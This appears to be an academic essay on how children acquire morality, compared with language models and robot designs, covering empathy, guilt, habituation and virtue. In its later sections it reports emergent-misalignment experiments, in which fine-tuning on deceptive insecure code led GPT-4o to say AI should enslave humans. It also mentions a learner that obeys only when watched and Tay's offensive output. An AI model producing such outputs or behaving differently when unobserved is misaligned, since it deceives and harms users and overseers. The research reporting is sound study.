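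A child's moral input comes mostly from a few people who know her and are often talking about something she has just done. A language model's training text comes from millions of strangers, mostly adults, who weren't addressing the model. They write what they think is worth saying, so they rarely record everyday events such as a boy at nursery school getting his toy back, but they do write out explanations that hardly anyone gives a three-year-old. Cecilia Heyes's idea that people unintentionally reveal norms through their reactions and choice of words applies well to text, but only to the cues that survive in writing.

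The largest difference between how language models and children learn morality may be the consequences they face. Pretraining adjusts a language model to predict the word that the writer used, so if the writer was praising cruelty, praise is the correct prediction. The model's predictions don't hurt anyone in the story or change what it reads next. When a girl hits her brother, he cries, he may hit back, and later she may have to make up with him. Post-training does give a model's answers consequences, but these are mostly ratings of what it has said.

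That may be partly why language models' moral explanations are a poor guide to their behaviour. Lazar separates the ability to recognise reasons from the disposition to act on them, and Snoswell and colleagues hold that language models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. Children also don't always do what they say is right, but a child who keeps extra stickers does so because she wants them. A language model's lapses need another explanation, so the resemblance to children's lapses is weak.

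### What text shows can be learned

Language models still support some claims about learnability. A general-purpose learner with no built-in moral rules can learn from text the difference between lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them, and it does so in pretraining, before anyone rewards it for good answers. This is evidence against the view that such distinctions can't be learned from language without inborn moral principles.

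A language model's success in learning moral distinctions from text doesn't show that a child could learn them from what she hears, because the model's input is so much richer than hers. This difference matters most for the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Susan Dwyer asked how children learn it when adults say "don't" to both kinds of act. Internet text contains many statements that hurting people is wrong whatever the law or a superior permits, and even reports of Turiel's experiments on the distinction. A language model that draws the distinction after training on such text doesn't explain how children learn it.

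The claim that children learn the way language models do has even less support. None of these studies compares a model's errors with those of children of a given age, and only the work on OLMo follows a single model as it learns.

The gap in input is the easiest of these problems to work on. Researchers could apply Warstadt and Bowman's ablation method to a small model trained on no more words than a five-year-old has heard, saving copies during training. Asking each copy the questions about hitting and humming would show when, if ever, the model began to distinguish the two kinds of rule.

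## Feeling, the body and caregivers

Even if a language model were trained on only as many words as a five-year-old has heard, nobody would have looked after it, and it would never have been hungry or hurt, or minded making somebody cry. Some critics think feeling and dependence on adults are causes of moral development, so a model without them leaves out part of what it is meant to explain.

The critics are right if changing a child's feelings, body or caregivers changes what the child learns. Suppose a girl felt much less for other children, or her parents never mentioned the harm she did. If she would then learn something different about hitting, a model has to represent feelings and parents in some form. Otherwise the model can leave them out. Researchers can rarely make such changes, so most of the evidence comes from comparing children who already differ in these ways.

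Feeling may also get in the way of acting morally, since a girl in a rage is more likely to hit. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* lists the role of emotions among the open questions of machine ethics. It contrasts the Stoics, who stressed the harm emotions do to moral decisions, with David Hume, who stressed the motivating power of moral sentiments.

### Parents who explain the harm

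The psychologist Martin Hoffman worked out in detail how empathy might become moral. He thought babies can't at first tell other people's distress from their own, and that this is why newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry. A toddler who sees a friend crying may fetch her own mother, even though his is in the room. She knows he is upset but assumes that what comforts her will comfort him. Older children can work out what the other person needs.

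To feel guilty, a child must also see that she caused the distress. Hoffman thought parents teach this by pointing out the harm ("He's crying because you pushed him"), which he called induction. A firm tone gets the child's attention, the explanation directs it to the victim, and her empathy turns into guilt. If the parent is too frightening, she attends to her own fear instead. After many such episodes, she remembers that hitting hurts people but forgets who told her, so the thought seems to be her own. This would explain why the teacher's permission makes no difference to the four-year-old.

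Hoffman and Saltzstein found in 1967 that twelve-year-olds whose mothers explained harm tended to show more guilt, while those whose mothers relied on force tended to show less. But the pattern held mainly in middle-class families. Parents may explain more to children who listen, and they share genes with their children, so the correlation is fairly weak evidence that explaining causes guilt.

In a 1979 study by Zahn-Waxler, Radke-Yarrow and King, mothers recorded what happened when their toddlers hurt someone. Toddlers made amends more often if their mothers explained the harm with strong feeling, while calm reasoning seemed to have little effect. This study is also correlational, but if the pattern is causal, it matters for language models because training text can convey the content of the mother's explanation but not the effect of her being upset with the child.

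### Guilt and willing compliance

Grazyna Kochanska studied guilt by giving toddlers an object that supposedly meant a lot to the experimenter and was rigged to fall apart in their hands. Observers recorded whether the toddlers looked away, squirmed or seemed upset. The experimenter then showed each child an intact copy and said the damage wasn't the child's fault. Children who showed more guilt in these sessions tended to break fewer rules later.

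Kochanska also distinguished two kinds of obedience. Some toddlers who are told to leave attractive toys alone do so willingly, and may even repeat the rule to themselves. Others obey only because their mother keeps reminding them. The willing children are more likely to keep the rule when their mother leaves the room. Willing obedience was more common where mother and child enjoyed each other's company and responded readily to each other.

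A reward learner easily reproduces the boy's behaviour. If it can detect whether the mother is present and is penalised only when she is, it will learn to leave the toys alone only in her presence. To reproduce the girl's behaviour, a modeller has to add something else. One candidate is Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' program, in which a learner adopts the values of those it cares about.

Kochanska found that gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful toddlers but made little difference in fearless ones, for whom a secure bond with the mother mattered more. Her studies are better evidence of causation than Hoffman and Saltzstein's because they followed the same children for years, so the parenting came before the outcome. But an easy-going toddler may be both more willing to obey and easier to get on with, so even these studies can't establish that the relationship produced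 the conscience.

### What psychopathy shows

If children learn that hitting differs from eating snacks on the floor because hitting makes people cry, then people who are hardly affected by crying should confuse the two kinds of rule. James Blair tested this prediction in 1995 by putting Elliot Turiel's questions to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths mostly failed to draw the moral/conventional distinction, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less than the other offenders did. Unexpectedly, they treated breaches of convention as wrong even if an authority allowed them, as though every rule were moral. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed.

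In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed that incentive by telling prisoners how many of the listed acts were moral violations, so calling everything wrong would no longer help. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they identified the violations. The evidence that psychopaths can't draw the distinction is therefore weak. Even strong evidence would be hard to interpret, because adult offenders differ from other people in many ways besides what they feel.

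In a 1996 study, Blair found that autistic children who failed tests of understanding other people's beliefs still drew the moral/conventional distinction. This kind of empathy therefore doesn't seem necessary for drawing the distinction, though another kind might matter.

Psychopathy may be better evidence about moral conduct than about moral judgement. Many psychopaths can say that hitting is wrong but hit people anyway. If a lack of feeling explains this, a model without feeling might account for a four-year-old's answers to moral questions but not for what she does when another child has the toy she wants.

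### Attachment and early care

In *The ABC of moral development*, Govrin (2014) gives caregivers an even larger role. He argues that just as a baby born able to learn to speak does so only if people speak to her, she develops moral faculties only if somebody meets her needs and protects her. In her first year she learns patterns of interaction, such as what her mother does when she cries, and comes to expect them.

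Govrin thinks these expectations remain in adult moral judgement. On his account, people judging a conflict first decide which party is more like a dependent child and which more like an independent adult. They then ask whether the adult-like party behaved as adults should towards children. A surgeon who leaves in the middle of an operation to see a show has failed someone who depended on him. If he left because he had a heart attack, he looks like a dependent himself, and we judge him less severely. Age alone doesn't decide who counts as the adult. Parents who scold a three-year-old for pulling his baby sister's hair are treating him as the adult of the pair.

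The account fits cases of neglect and cruelty well, but seems to fit a fight between equals or a broken promise between friends less well. Its causal claim has little support. Govrin calls the findings he draws on preliminary and says there is no direct evidence of how infants learn moral principles. He also relies on the finding that infants preferred helpers, which ManyBabies 4 has since put in doubt. And even if adults do see conflicts in terms of dependence, they could have learned to do so after infancy, for example by looking after a younger brother at age five.

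Better causal evidence comes from Bucharest, where researchers randomly assigned young children from institutions to foster families or to the usual care. Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that boys in the foster group had fewer callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt, in early adolescence than boys in the other group. They found no such effect in girls. Because the assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to come from the boys' genes or temperaments. But the trial compared family life with severe deprivation, so it doesn't show that ordinary differences between parents matter as much. It also didn't test whether the children could tell moral rules from conventional ones.

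### From artificial pain to shared pain

Some roboticists want to build agents that include the missing causes of moral competence. *Towards Artificial Empathy* (Asada, 2014) uses the synthetic method, which involves forming a hypothesis about how empathy develops, simulating it, testing it on robots, animals or people, and revising it.

Asada's simplest stage is emotional contagion, in which one animal catches another's emotion without knowing the cause. In one experiment, a mouse watched another mouse get electric shocks while a tone sounded. The observer later froze at the tone, although it had never been shocked. Empathy in the stricter sense requires distinguishing one's own state from somebody else's. Sympathy goes further, since a sympathetic person can feel concern for someone in pain without sharing the pain.

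Caregivers help infants learn to tell themselves apart from others. Asada suggests that young infants mistake a caregiver's actions for their own, partly because their senses are too immature to tell the difference. The caregiver adjusts to what the baby does, then gradually helps less. Games such as passing a ball back and forth teach the baby when to act and when to hold back.

Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics*, proposes a sequence that starts with pain. A robot has an artificial nervous system that registers the location, strength and type of a damaging contact, and the robot stores this information with the cause. When it sees another agent in a similar situation, it shares the pain, recalls its own experience and acts to reduce the other's pain. Asada expects a first form of morality to emerge from this, and thinks such robots could also deserve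 moral consideration.

Researchers have worked on several parts of this separately. Kuehn and Haddadin designed an artificial nervous system that makes a robot react by reflex to contact that might damage it. Asada's group developed a soft touch sensor. Members of the group also modelled how poor early vision could lead a learner to link other people's movements with its own, and how a learner could find out what facial expressions mean from the way parents naturally respond to a baby. A robot that builds on these parts and helps because it shares another's pain is still a proposal.

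That move may also be harder than the sequence suggests. A robot that is pained by another's pain could relieve its own by looking away, as children sometimes do when someone's distress overwhelms them. Asada's scheme also places *schadenfreude*, or pleasure at another's misfortune, at the same advanced level as other socially developed emotions, so a robot could complete most of the sequence and still enjoy seeing others suffer.

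### Values that start in a robot's body

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, consider a robot that sees one agent hit another, who cries out. They want the robot to feel something like anger or compassion, see who was responsible, and step in. They list seven competences it would need:

1. Values of its own, which come from its body. The robot has internal quantities it must keep within limits, and simulated hormones.
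2. Development, so that it takes on values through dealings with people.
3. Social emotions, such as shame and pride.
4. Learning from watching what others do to each other and how they react.
5. Perceiving causes, so that it can tell who hurt whom.
6. Learning what its actions lead to.
7. Working out what others are trying to do, so that it can help or hinder them.

The emotions are simple enough to write down. The robot's state $E$ records amounts of hope, fear, relief and frustration, and its overall value is

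$$V(E) = \text{hope} - \text{fear} + \text{relief} - \text{frustration}$$

After an event, the value of the new state is the value of what happened minus the value of what the robot expected:

$$V(E_{t+1}) = V(E_t) - V(E'_t)$$

If the robot expects a scolding worth −6 and gets only a cross look worth −2, its next state has a value of +4, which is relief. If it expects praise worth 5 and gets 1, the value is −4, which is frustration. This value closely resembles the prediction error in reinforcement learning.

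Balkenius and colleagues treat shame as the expectation of social punishment, such as scorn. A robot would therefore feel no shame about hitting someone if it was sure nobody saw, or if a teacher had allowed it. The value it has learned from victims' cries could still count against hitting, because permission doesn't change that value. Nobody cries when a child eats a snack on the floor, and if the teacher allows it, nobody frowns either. So the design could in principle produce both of the four-year-old's answers.

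A robot could learn from a stranger's cry only if the cry is bad for the robot itself. The design makes this possible by having the robot mirror other agents' reactions in its own emotional system, much as Peter Railton's account of moral learning starts with sympathy. Even then, the robot might learn the wrong lesson. Balkenius and colleagues concede that a robot that sees someone get hit might come to think less of the victim.

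Balkenius and colleagues outline the robot but report no test of the whole system. Cañamero's group had already worked on parts of it, including robots that form attachment-like bonds and one that relies on a person's responses to regulate its arousal while exploring a new place. Balkenius and colleagues also admit that their robot has no language and probably couldn't learn why flying a flag upside down offends people. They chose hitting because it visibly hurts someone.

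Some expect that a robot with a body and a history among people would live in a world similar to ours. Rini (2017), in *Raising good robots*, doubts that it would be very similar. If morality comes from a creature's nature, then robots, which don't have children or eat as we do, should develop their own concerns, and might be as careful with sofas as we are with babies. Someone using a robot to model a child faces a smaller version of this problem, because a low battery isn't the same as hunger and may lead to different values.

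### A moral childhood

Pritchard's reply to Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*, is about a moral agent's upbringing rather than its parts. Wallach and Allen discuss progress in small steps towards a full artificial moral agent, though they don't claim that anyone is close to building one. Pritchard asks what should happen to the partly developed agents built along the way. People care about children's moral development because they will later entrust children with responsibilities, and they hope children will become complete moral agents. It isn't clear what the equivalent hope would be for a partly developed machine, which may stay as it is and which people may already rely on.

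Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how different a machine's early learning can be from a childhood. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from users, and shut it down after it began praising Hitler within hours. Rini takes this as a sign that people won't tolerate being offended while a machine learns. By contrast, when a boy comes home using a racist word, his parents reprimand him and continue to raise him.

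In *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee?*, Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023) draw a different lesson from Tay. They argue that developers should educate algorithms instead of merely training them, much as parents educate children by choosing their books, keeping some films from them and setting an example. The comparison covers what a child learns from, but it leaves out her concern for what her mother thinks of her, which the research on willing compliance suggests is important.

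Adults also blame children, thank them and expect apologies from them. In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson called attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive, and contrasted them with treating someone as a problem to manage. He remarked that parents of young children do some of both, and the balance shifts as the child grows. A father who tells his two-year-old son "That was unkind, say sorry" treats the boy as slightly more responsible than he is, without thinking him fully to blame. Being treated this way may be part of how the boy becomes responsible.

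McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, develops this thought into a theory and contrasts it with two other readings of Strawson. The first compares being responsible to being fashionable, because it depends only on satisfying the community's norms for blame. A community could then make robots responsible by changing its norms. The second compares it to being red, because our reactions detect a capacity to understand demands and live up to them that people have independently of those reactions. A modeller studying how that capacity develops could then ignore blame. McGeer thinks instead that reactive attitudes help to create and sustain the capacity. If she is right, a model of moral development needs someone who holds the learner responsible.

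McGeer's argument is philosophical, and the studies of parents don't settle it. A mother who explains harm with feeling is holding her child responsible, but she is also giving the child information. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would have to compare children who hear the same facts about the harm, some from adults who expect better of them and some from adults who don't.

### Guilt in a simulation

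A modeller can reply to much of this that a model needn't have the properties it represents. John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, as part of his argument that a program that simulates understanding doesn't thereby understand anything. But meteorologists can still use the simulation to study how rain floods fields, and a modeller can use simulated guilt to study how guilt leads a child to apologise, even if the simulated child feels nothing.

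Hoffman's account can illustrate this. Let $e$ be how much another child's distress upsets the girl, $r$, between 0 and 1, how far she believes she caused it, and $g$ her guilt:

$$g = r \times e$$

If a girl's $e$ is 5 and her mother's explanation raises $r$ from 0.2 to 0.9, her guilt rises from 1 to 4.5. For a girl whose $e$ is 0.5, the same explanation raises guilt only from 0.1 to 0.45. The equation therefore predicts that explaining harm increases guilt most in children who already feel for others, which researchers could test. Permission to hit changes neither $e$ nor $r$, so guilt stays the same, while eating a permitted snack upsets nobody. These predictions are informative whether or not the computer feels guilt.

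The reply works, then, when feelings matter because of their causes and effects, and the variable has the same ones. Often it will lack some of them. Real guilt can keep a child awake, make her avoid the boy she hit, or show on her face so that her mother forgives her sooner. A critic who points out that these effects are missing has found a fault in one model, and the modeller can try to add them. Weather models are good because people know how water and air behave, but nobody knows the laws of guilt nearly so well, so a modeller who writes $g = r \times e$ is mostly guessing.

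A simulation of moral learning can be useful even if the machine feels nothing, just as a simulated storm can be useful without wetting the floor. This defence doesn't help anyone who claims that the machine itself is a moral agent. Balkenius and colleagues say that the competences they describe lay the foundation for robots that can feel guilt, but a variable called guilt doesn't show that a robot feels any. The defence also helps less when real people have to bring the machine up, because adults who believe that its remorse is only a number may not forgive it or expect better of it as they would a child. The modeller can simulate the parents as well, but then has to know how parents react.

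The reply would fail completely if felt experience affected behaviour in ways that no such variable could capture. Perhaps a girl learns what is bad about pain only by feeling it, and this knowledge makes her reject the teacher's permission. A modeller could still enter a number for pain and give it the right effects, but the model wouldn't explain why pain has them. Many philosophers reject this possibility because they think any state with all the causes and effects of pain would be pain. Others think that experience is something extra but doesn't affect behaviour, so a model of behaviour can omit it. Only those who think that experience has effects of its own can raise this objection, and it is hard to test because nobody can remove a child's feelings and keep all their other effects.

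People with a rare condition that leaves them unable to feel physical pain from birth provide a partial test of whether a child must first feel pain to learn that hitting hurts. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer reported in 2006 that twelve of them recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else, and rated painful situations described in words much as other people did. They tended to give lower ratings to videos of injuries when they couldn't see or hear the victim react. So a child probably doesn't need to have felt pain to learn that hitting hurts, though having felt it may help her judge an injury when the victim shows no reaction. But these people had felt fear, grief and disappointment, and had grown up with parents who comforted them, so the study can't show what a learner with no feelings at all would miss.

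## Habit, moral perception and acting for the right reasons

Parents also make their children practise. A father tells his daughter to give a boy his turn on the swing, and she does so long before she would have thought of it herself. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become good this way. He thought nature gives people only the capacity for virtue, which habit then develops, whereas a stone cannot be trained to rise, however often it is thrown, because it falls by nature. People become just by doing just acts, as they learn the lyre by playing it. But playing also produces bad lyre players, so the learner needs a teacher, and Aristotle thought the habits of early youth make all the difference.

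### Doing just acts before being just

This account, called habituation, raises a puzzle. If giving up the swing is a just act, the girl who does it seems to be just already, with nothing left to acquire.

Aristotle replies in a chapter that one translation calls *The conditions of virtuous action as distinct from artistic production*. A man may write a correct sentence by luck or because somebody tells him what to write, but he is a grammarian only if he writes it from his own knowledge. Similarly, someone acts justly in the full sense only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a settled character. The girl does what a just person would do, but not yet in the way a just person would. Aristotle's distinction is close to the one between moral performance and moral competence.

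The reply removes the contradiction but doesn't explain how the girl learns. Repetition might make her behaviour more settled, but the habit she forms could just as easily be one of obeying her father.

In his 1980 essay "Aristotle on Learning to Be Good", Myles Burnyeat argued that practice changes what the learner enjoys. A child needs a parent to tell her which acts are just, but by doing them she finds out for herself that they are worth doing, and comes to enjoy them because they are just. Smith (1988) points out that, on this reading, habituation gives her a kind of knowledge as well as automatic responses.

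One objection is that a girl who wants the swing won't enjoy giving it up, however often she does it. Aristotle admits that brave acts often bring wounds and little pleasure. Some scholars therefore think that people learn virtue mainly through pain. On their view, the learner first fears punishment, then feels ashamed of acting badly, and later regrets it. This fits the research on guilt in toddlers better, though a child could learn through both pleasure and pain.

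On either account, the learner's idea of what is good changes. In reinforcement learning it usually stays fixed, because the designer decides what counts as a reward. A machine that became good as Aristotle describes would have to start by valuing other people's approval and come to value fairness. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' program does change its values, but not through practice.

### Seeing what a situation calls for

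McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes the result of a good upbringing as a form of perception. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason alone. If he also needed the reward of a good reputation to motivate him, the act wouldn't show kindness. He doesn't need the word "kind" and only has to see the act as the thing to do, a condition that a four-year-old could meet.

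McDowell also follows Aristotle in distinguishing virtue from continence, or successful self-control. A girl who longs to hit a boy to get his toy, and stops herself, is continent. McDowell thinks a virtuous girl doesn't weigh the boy's pain against the toy at all. Once she sees that hitting would hurt him, his pain "silences" the toy as a reason, meaning that getting it no longer counts in favor of hitting him.

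A modeller could build a learner that adds up the considerations for and against hitting, as Guarini's network roughly does, or one that sets the toy's value to zero whenever somebody would get hurt. The two would behave alike until the toy became attractive enough, and then only the first would hit. Mao and colleagues' method, which makes an agent give up more and more to behave well, could help tell them apart. The test isn't conclusive, because McDowell allows that the size of a danger can affect whether courage requires facing it.

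McDowell thinks no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows. However careful the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. Kindness, for example, usually means attending to people's feelings, but sometimes what matters is that someone has a right to something, even if this upsets somebody else. So a kind person must also be able to recognise what is fair. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single complex sensitivity, and that nobody fully has one without the rest.

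Yet children learn from a few examples and some talk about them. If they had to work out a universal formula from so little, McDowell says, they would need a leap of divination. He thinks instead that such teaching changes which similarities a child notices, and that it works because teacher and child share a human nature and a way of living. Nichols's learner does not need this leap when the rules are simple, because it has only a few to choose between. But something has to limit which rules it considers, and McDowell could say that the shared way of living does this.

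*Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* objects that McDowell conflates two products of upbringing, practical wisdom and the ethical outlook of a particular community. A child in Bhubaneswar and a child in Boston might both grow up wise and still disagree about whether widows may eat fish. Conversely, a machine could learn one community's outlook but lack the practical wisdom to apply it to new cases.

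### Whether uncodifiable means unlearnable

In *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2024), the philosopher Joris Graff uses McDowell's ideas, among others, to argue that machines are unlikely to become fully morally competent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral competence requires moral sensitivity, the skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how they matter.
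2. This skill is uncodified, so no fixed set of rules captures it.
3. A machine that works from fixed rules therefore lacks it.
4. A machine that learns from examples can acquire it only by generalising from them as people do.
5. People generalise as they do because they share a form of life, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the interests, feelings and responses that people who live together have in common.
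6. Machines don't share this form of life, so they are liable to generalise in the wrong way.

Premises 2 and 3 are a good argument against programming a machine with a list of principles. They don't show that a machine can't learn the skill, because "uncodifiable" can mean two things. It may mean that nobody can state the skill as principles that a person without it could apply, or that no program could have it. McDowell's examples support only the first. Nobody can state rules that would let someone deaf to sarcasm tell a sarcastic remark from a sincere one, but it doesn't follow that no network could learn to tell them apart. A trained network does follow a program, but like Churchland's face-reading network, it needn't contain a stated rule for what it recognises.

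The argument against learning machines therefore depends on the form of life. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2, writes the even numbers up to 1,000, and then continues 1,004, 1,008, thinking he is still doing the same thing. His earlier answers fit both the rule he was taught and the one he is following. A machine that had learned to judge hitting from thousands of examples might similarly judge as people do until it met a new kind of case.

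This is a real risk, and people avoid it in the way premise 5 describes, but it doesn't follow that there is no other way. Language models learn from text in which people constantly compare cases and correct one another's comparisons, so they get a good deal of the human form of life at second hand. Whether that is enough is an empirical question. Kilov and colleagues found that some models were worse than people at noticing what mattered in unfamiliar cases, which gives Graff some support, though those models are now old.

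Wittgenstein's example also applies to children, since a child's past answers never guarantee the next one. Adults are confident that she will go on correctly mostly because she is like them in many other ways. A machine is less like them, so the same correct answers should make them less confident about it. Graff accepts that machines may still be useful in restricted areas of public morality, where less depends on moral sensitivity.

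### Virtues as numbers

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) presents what he calls the first technical implementation of artificial virtuous agents in moral simulations. In a tragedy of the commons, everyone does worse because each person looks after only their own interests. In the simulation, a hundred agents live on an island with no food. Each day they cross bridges to four other islands, only one of which has food, and each crossing carries a 10% chance of falling into the water.

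An agent can ask another where the food is, beg for food, or call for help if it falls into the water. Each agent has three numbers between −1 and +1 that determine how it responds to these requests. It tells the truth if its honesty is above 0 and gives food if its generosity is above 0. It attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the strength of the current, which also varies between −1 and +1. Stenseke bases these scales on Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes, so for courage, −1 is cowardice and +1 is recklessness.

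A failed rescue drowns both agents. If $s$ is the strength of the current, a rescue succeeds with probability $(1-s)/2$. Suppose that all strengths are equally likely and only one agent is near enough to help. For an agent with courage $c$, the average number of survivors out of the two is then

$$\frac{5 - c^2}{4}$$

This value is 1.25 when courage is 0, and 1 when courage is at either extreme, so always jumping in saves no more lives than never jumping in. Aristotle's mean is the best setting here because of how the simulation calculates danger.

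After each response, the agent slightly adjusts the relevant virtue, depending on whether the result was good by its own measure of flourishing. Stenseke compared a selfish measure, one based on praise and blame from other agents, and one that mixed selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also learn from exemplars. An agent met another at random and copied all its virtues if the other had the same measure of flourishing and was doing better by it. New agents replaced the dead, usually with the average virtues of two others.

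The table gives average death rates after 1,000 rounds, over ten repetitions.

| Measure of flourishing | No exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless mixed | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Selfish agents did worst because they never rescued anyone or shared food. Agents that learned from praise did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing, because others praised them for every rescue, however strong the current, and they learned to be reckless. Exemplars helped only the agents with mixed aims, and only slightly. They didn't help selfish agents, whose exemplar was whichever agent had been most successful at being selfish.

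Parents who praise a child for every generous act could make a similar mistake. But the agents learn much less than a child does. Stenseke decided in advance which virtues there are, which situation calls for which virtue, and what counts as flourishing. He acknowledges that each kind of situation involves only one virtue, so the agents never face a conflict between honesty and kindness. This means they never exercise the ability that McDowell thinks virtue consists in, the ability to see which of several concerns matters in a particular situation. Stenseke's more general design includes a network for recognising situations, but in this simulation every call for help is already labelled as a matter of courage.

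Copying an exemplar also differs from habituation because the agent acquires someone else's character in one step. The girl on the swing has to practise sharing, and Burnyeat thinks she learns what is good about it through that practice.

### The nice teenager

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that a machine could acquire good habits, or at least behave as if it had. They compare such a machine to a nice teenager, who means well and usually acts well but lacks practical wisdom, the ability to tell what to do when good habits aren't enough. Habits are regular, so a machine might learn them from examples. But Groff and Symons think no machine could acquire practical wisdom, because it doesn't rest on rules or generalisations.

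Groff and Symons give the example of a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums but then gets the chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life. Some adults would forgive him for going, while a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. Engineers could train a machine both to keep promises and to recognise what makes a life go well, but Groff and Symons ask how it would decide between the two. It might need a third set of training examples to rank them, and that ranking might itself need to be ranked.

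This regress arises only if the machine learns each value separately. A network could instead train on whole cases that combine promises with once-in-a-lifetime concerts, as Guarini's network trained on cases that combined killing with escaping a burden. It might still rank them badly in new cases, but that would be a failure of training, and people fail in this way too. Groff and Symons also define practical wisdom partly as a power no program could have. The dispute is then about whether wise people really have such a power, which the geranium example doesn't settle.

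Even if they are right, their argument is no objection to using a machine as a model of a four-year-old. Aristotle thought that young people lack practical wisdom because they lack experience, so a machine with the morals of a nice teenager would be ahead of a four-year-old. It would fail only as a model of the later stage, when teenagers become wise adults.

### A bad habit in a language model

Stenseke's agents can't show whether practice in one kind of conduct forms a general character, because each virtue changes separately. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an experiment on language models later published in *Nature*, bears on this more directly. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects. In about 20% of its answers to a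 selected set of questions, it recommended something harmful or said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. In the *Nature* version, the rate reached 50% for some models.

One control is especially relevant to Aristotle. The researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user asked for the flaws to use in teaching a security class. This copy gave almost no harmful answers to the unrelated questions. Since the code was the same, what spread depended on whether the act was a deception. That is roughly what one would expect if a habit forms around what the learner thinks it is doing.

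Training on risky financial advice has a similar effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers gave this training to Llama-3.3-70B, another language model. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which they had found in the original model. One method raised the honesty score to 79.4%, well above its original level, but 24.2% of the answers were still misaligned.

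These results give limited support to the idea that moral traits are connected. Training in one kind of bad conduct produced other kinds, and making the model more honest removed some of them. But the model became more honest than it had ever been and still gave many bad answers, so its faults weren't all forms of dishonesty. Also, McDowell's claim is about the virtues, so a connection among vices wouldn't establish it. It would be more informative to train a model on thousands of examples of one narrow virtue, such as admitting mistakes in code, and test whether it became kinder or fairer.

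It is less clear that the training forms a new character. GPT-4o had read about many villains before it was trained on bad code, so the training may have made it act like one of them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that fits this. The narrow training did more damage on some questions than on others, and the researchers could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before that training. Even activity from the model that had only been pretrained was of some use in predicting this. They also varied the course of the training but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

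A child who practises lying also has dispositions already, and has heard stories about liars. But she hasn't read most of what people have written about wickedness, so she has to build more of her character, whereas the language model may only have to select one. Unlike the model, she also meets the people she deceives. And a model that answers well half the time or more lacks the settled character that Aristotle called vice. The experiment therefore shows that narrow conduct can have broad effects in one kind of learner. This is a how-possibly explanation of one part of habituation, but it doesn't show how anyone comes to choose good acts for their own sake.

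### The option to act wrongly

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, thinks choosing good acts in this way requires the ability to reject them. He imagines a maintenance robot whose slightly drunk colleague, Frank, is blocking a doorway and refuses to move. The robot believes that its taser would move him. It also believes that using the taser would be wrong, and that it ought to act on that belief. A robot that spared Frank only to avoid being dismantled would lack this last belief. It would behave correctly, but Podschwadek thinks it would deserve no moral praise.

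An agent that can endorse its moral beliefs can also examine them and withdraw its endorsement. Podschwadek thinks a clever machine might soon find a reason to do this, since ordinary moral rules conflict and leave many cases undecided. Engineers could prevent it by hard-wiring the rules, but then the machine would be good only in the sense that a tool is good when it works well.

The argument rests on an unsupported step from being able to question a rule to being able to break it. A woman may think hard about cruelty and find that she couldn't bring herself to be cruel. People don't praise her less for this, and on McDowell's view she may be more virtuous than someone who feels the temptation and overcomes it. It does follow from the argument that a designer who lets a machine examine its moral beliefs can't guarantee what it will conclude.

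Uncertainty about whether an artificial agent will come to endorse the rules it is taught is a problem for engineers but useful in a model of moral development. Podschwadek suggests that artificial agents might develop as children do, first obeying because others demand it and later coming to endorse the rules. But some children stop at obedience, and some teenagers reject what they learned at home. A program that always comes to endorse its lessons can't help explain those outcomes.

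The four-year-old probably has no beliefs about which of her beliefs should guide her. Podschwadek accepts that adults, too, mostly act out of habit. He thinks it matters that they became able to question their rules at some point in their development, though he doesn't say when.

### From duty, or merely in accordance with it

Immanuel Kant distinguished acting from duty from acting merely in accordance with it. His shopkeeper, who charges a child the same price as everyone else because honesty is good for business, acts only in accordance with duty. So does a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy. His help is right and deserves encouragement, but it has no moral worth in Kant's sense unless he would help because he ought to, even if grief had left him with no sympathy for anyone. Aristotle, as McDowell reads him, would admire the man who enjoys helping more than one who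 has to force himself to be generous, because the second man is only continent rather than virtuous.

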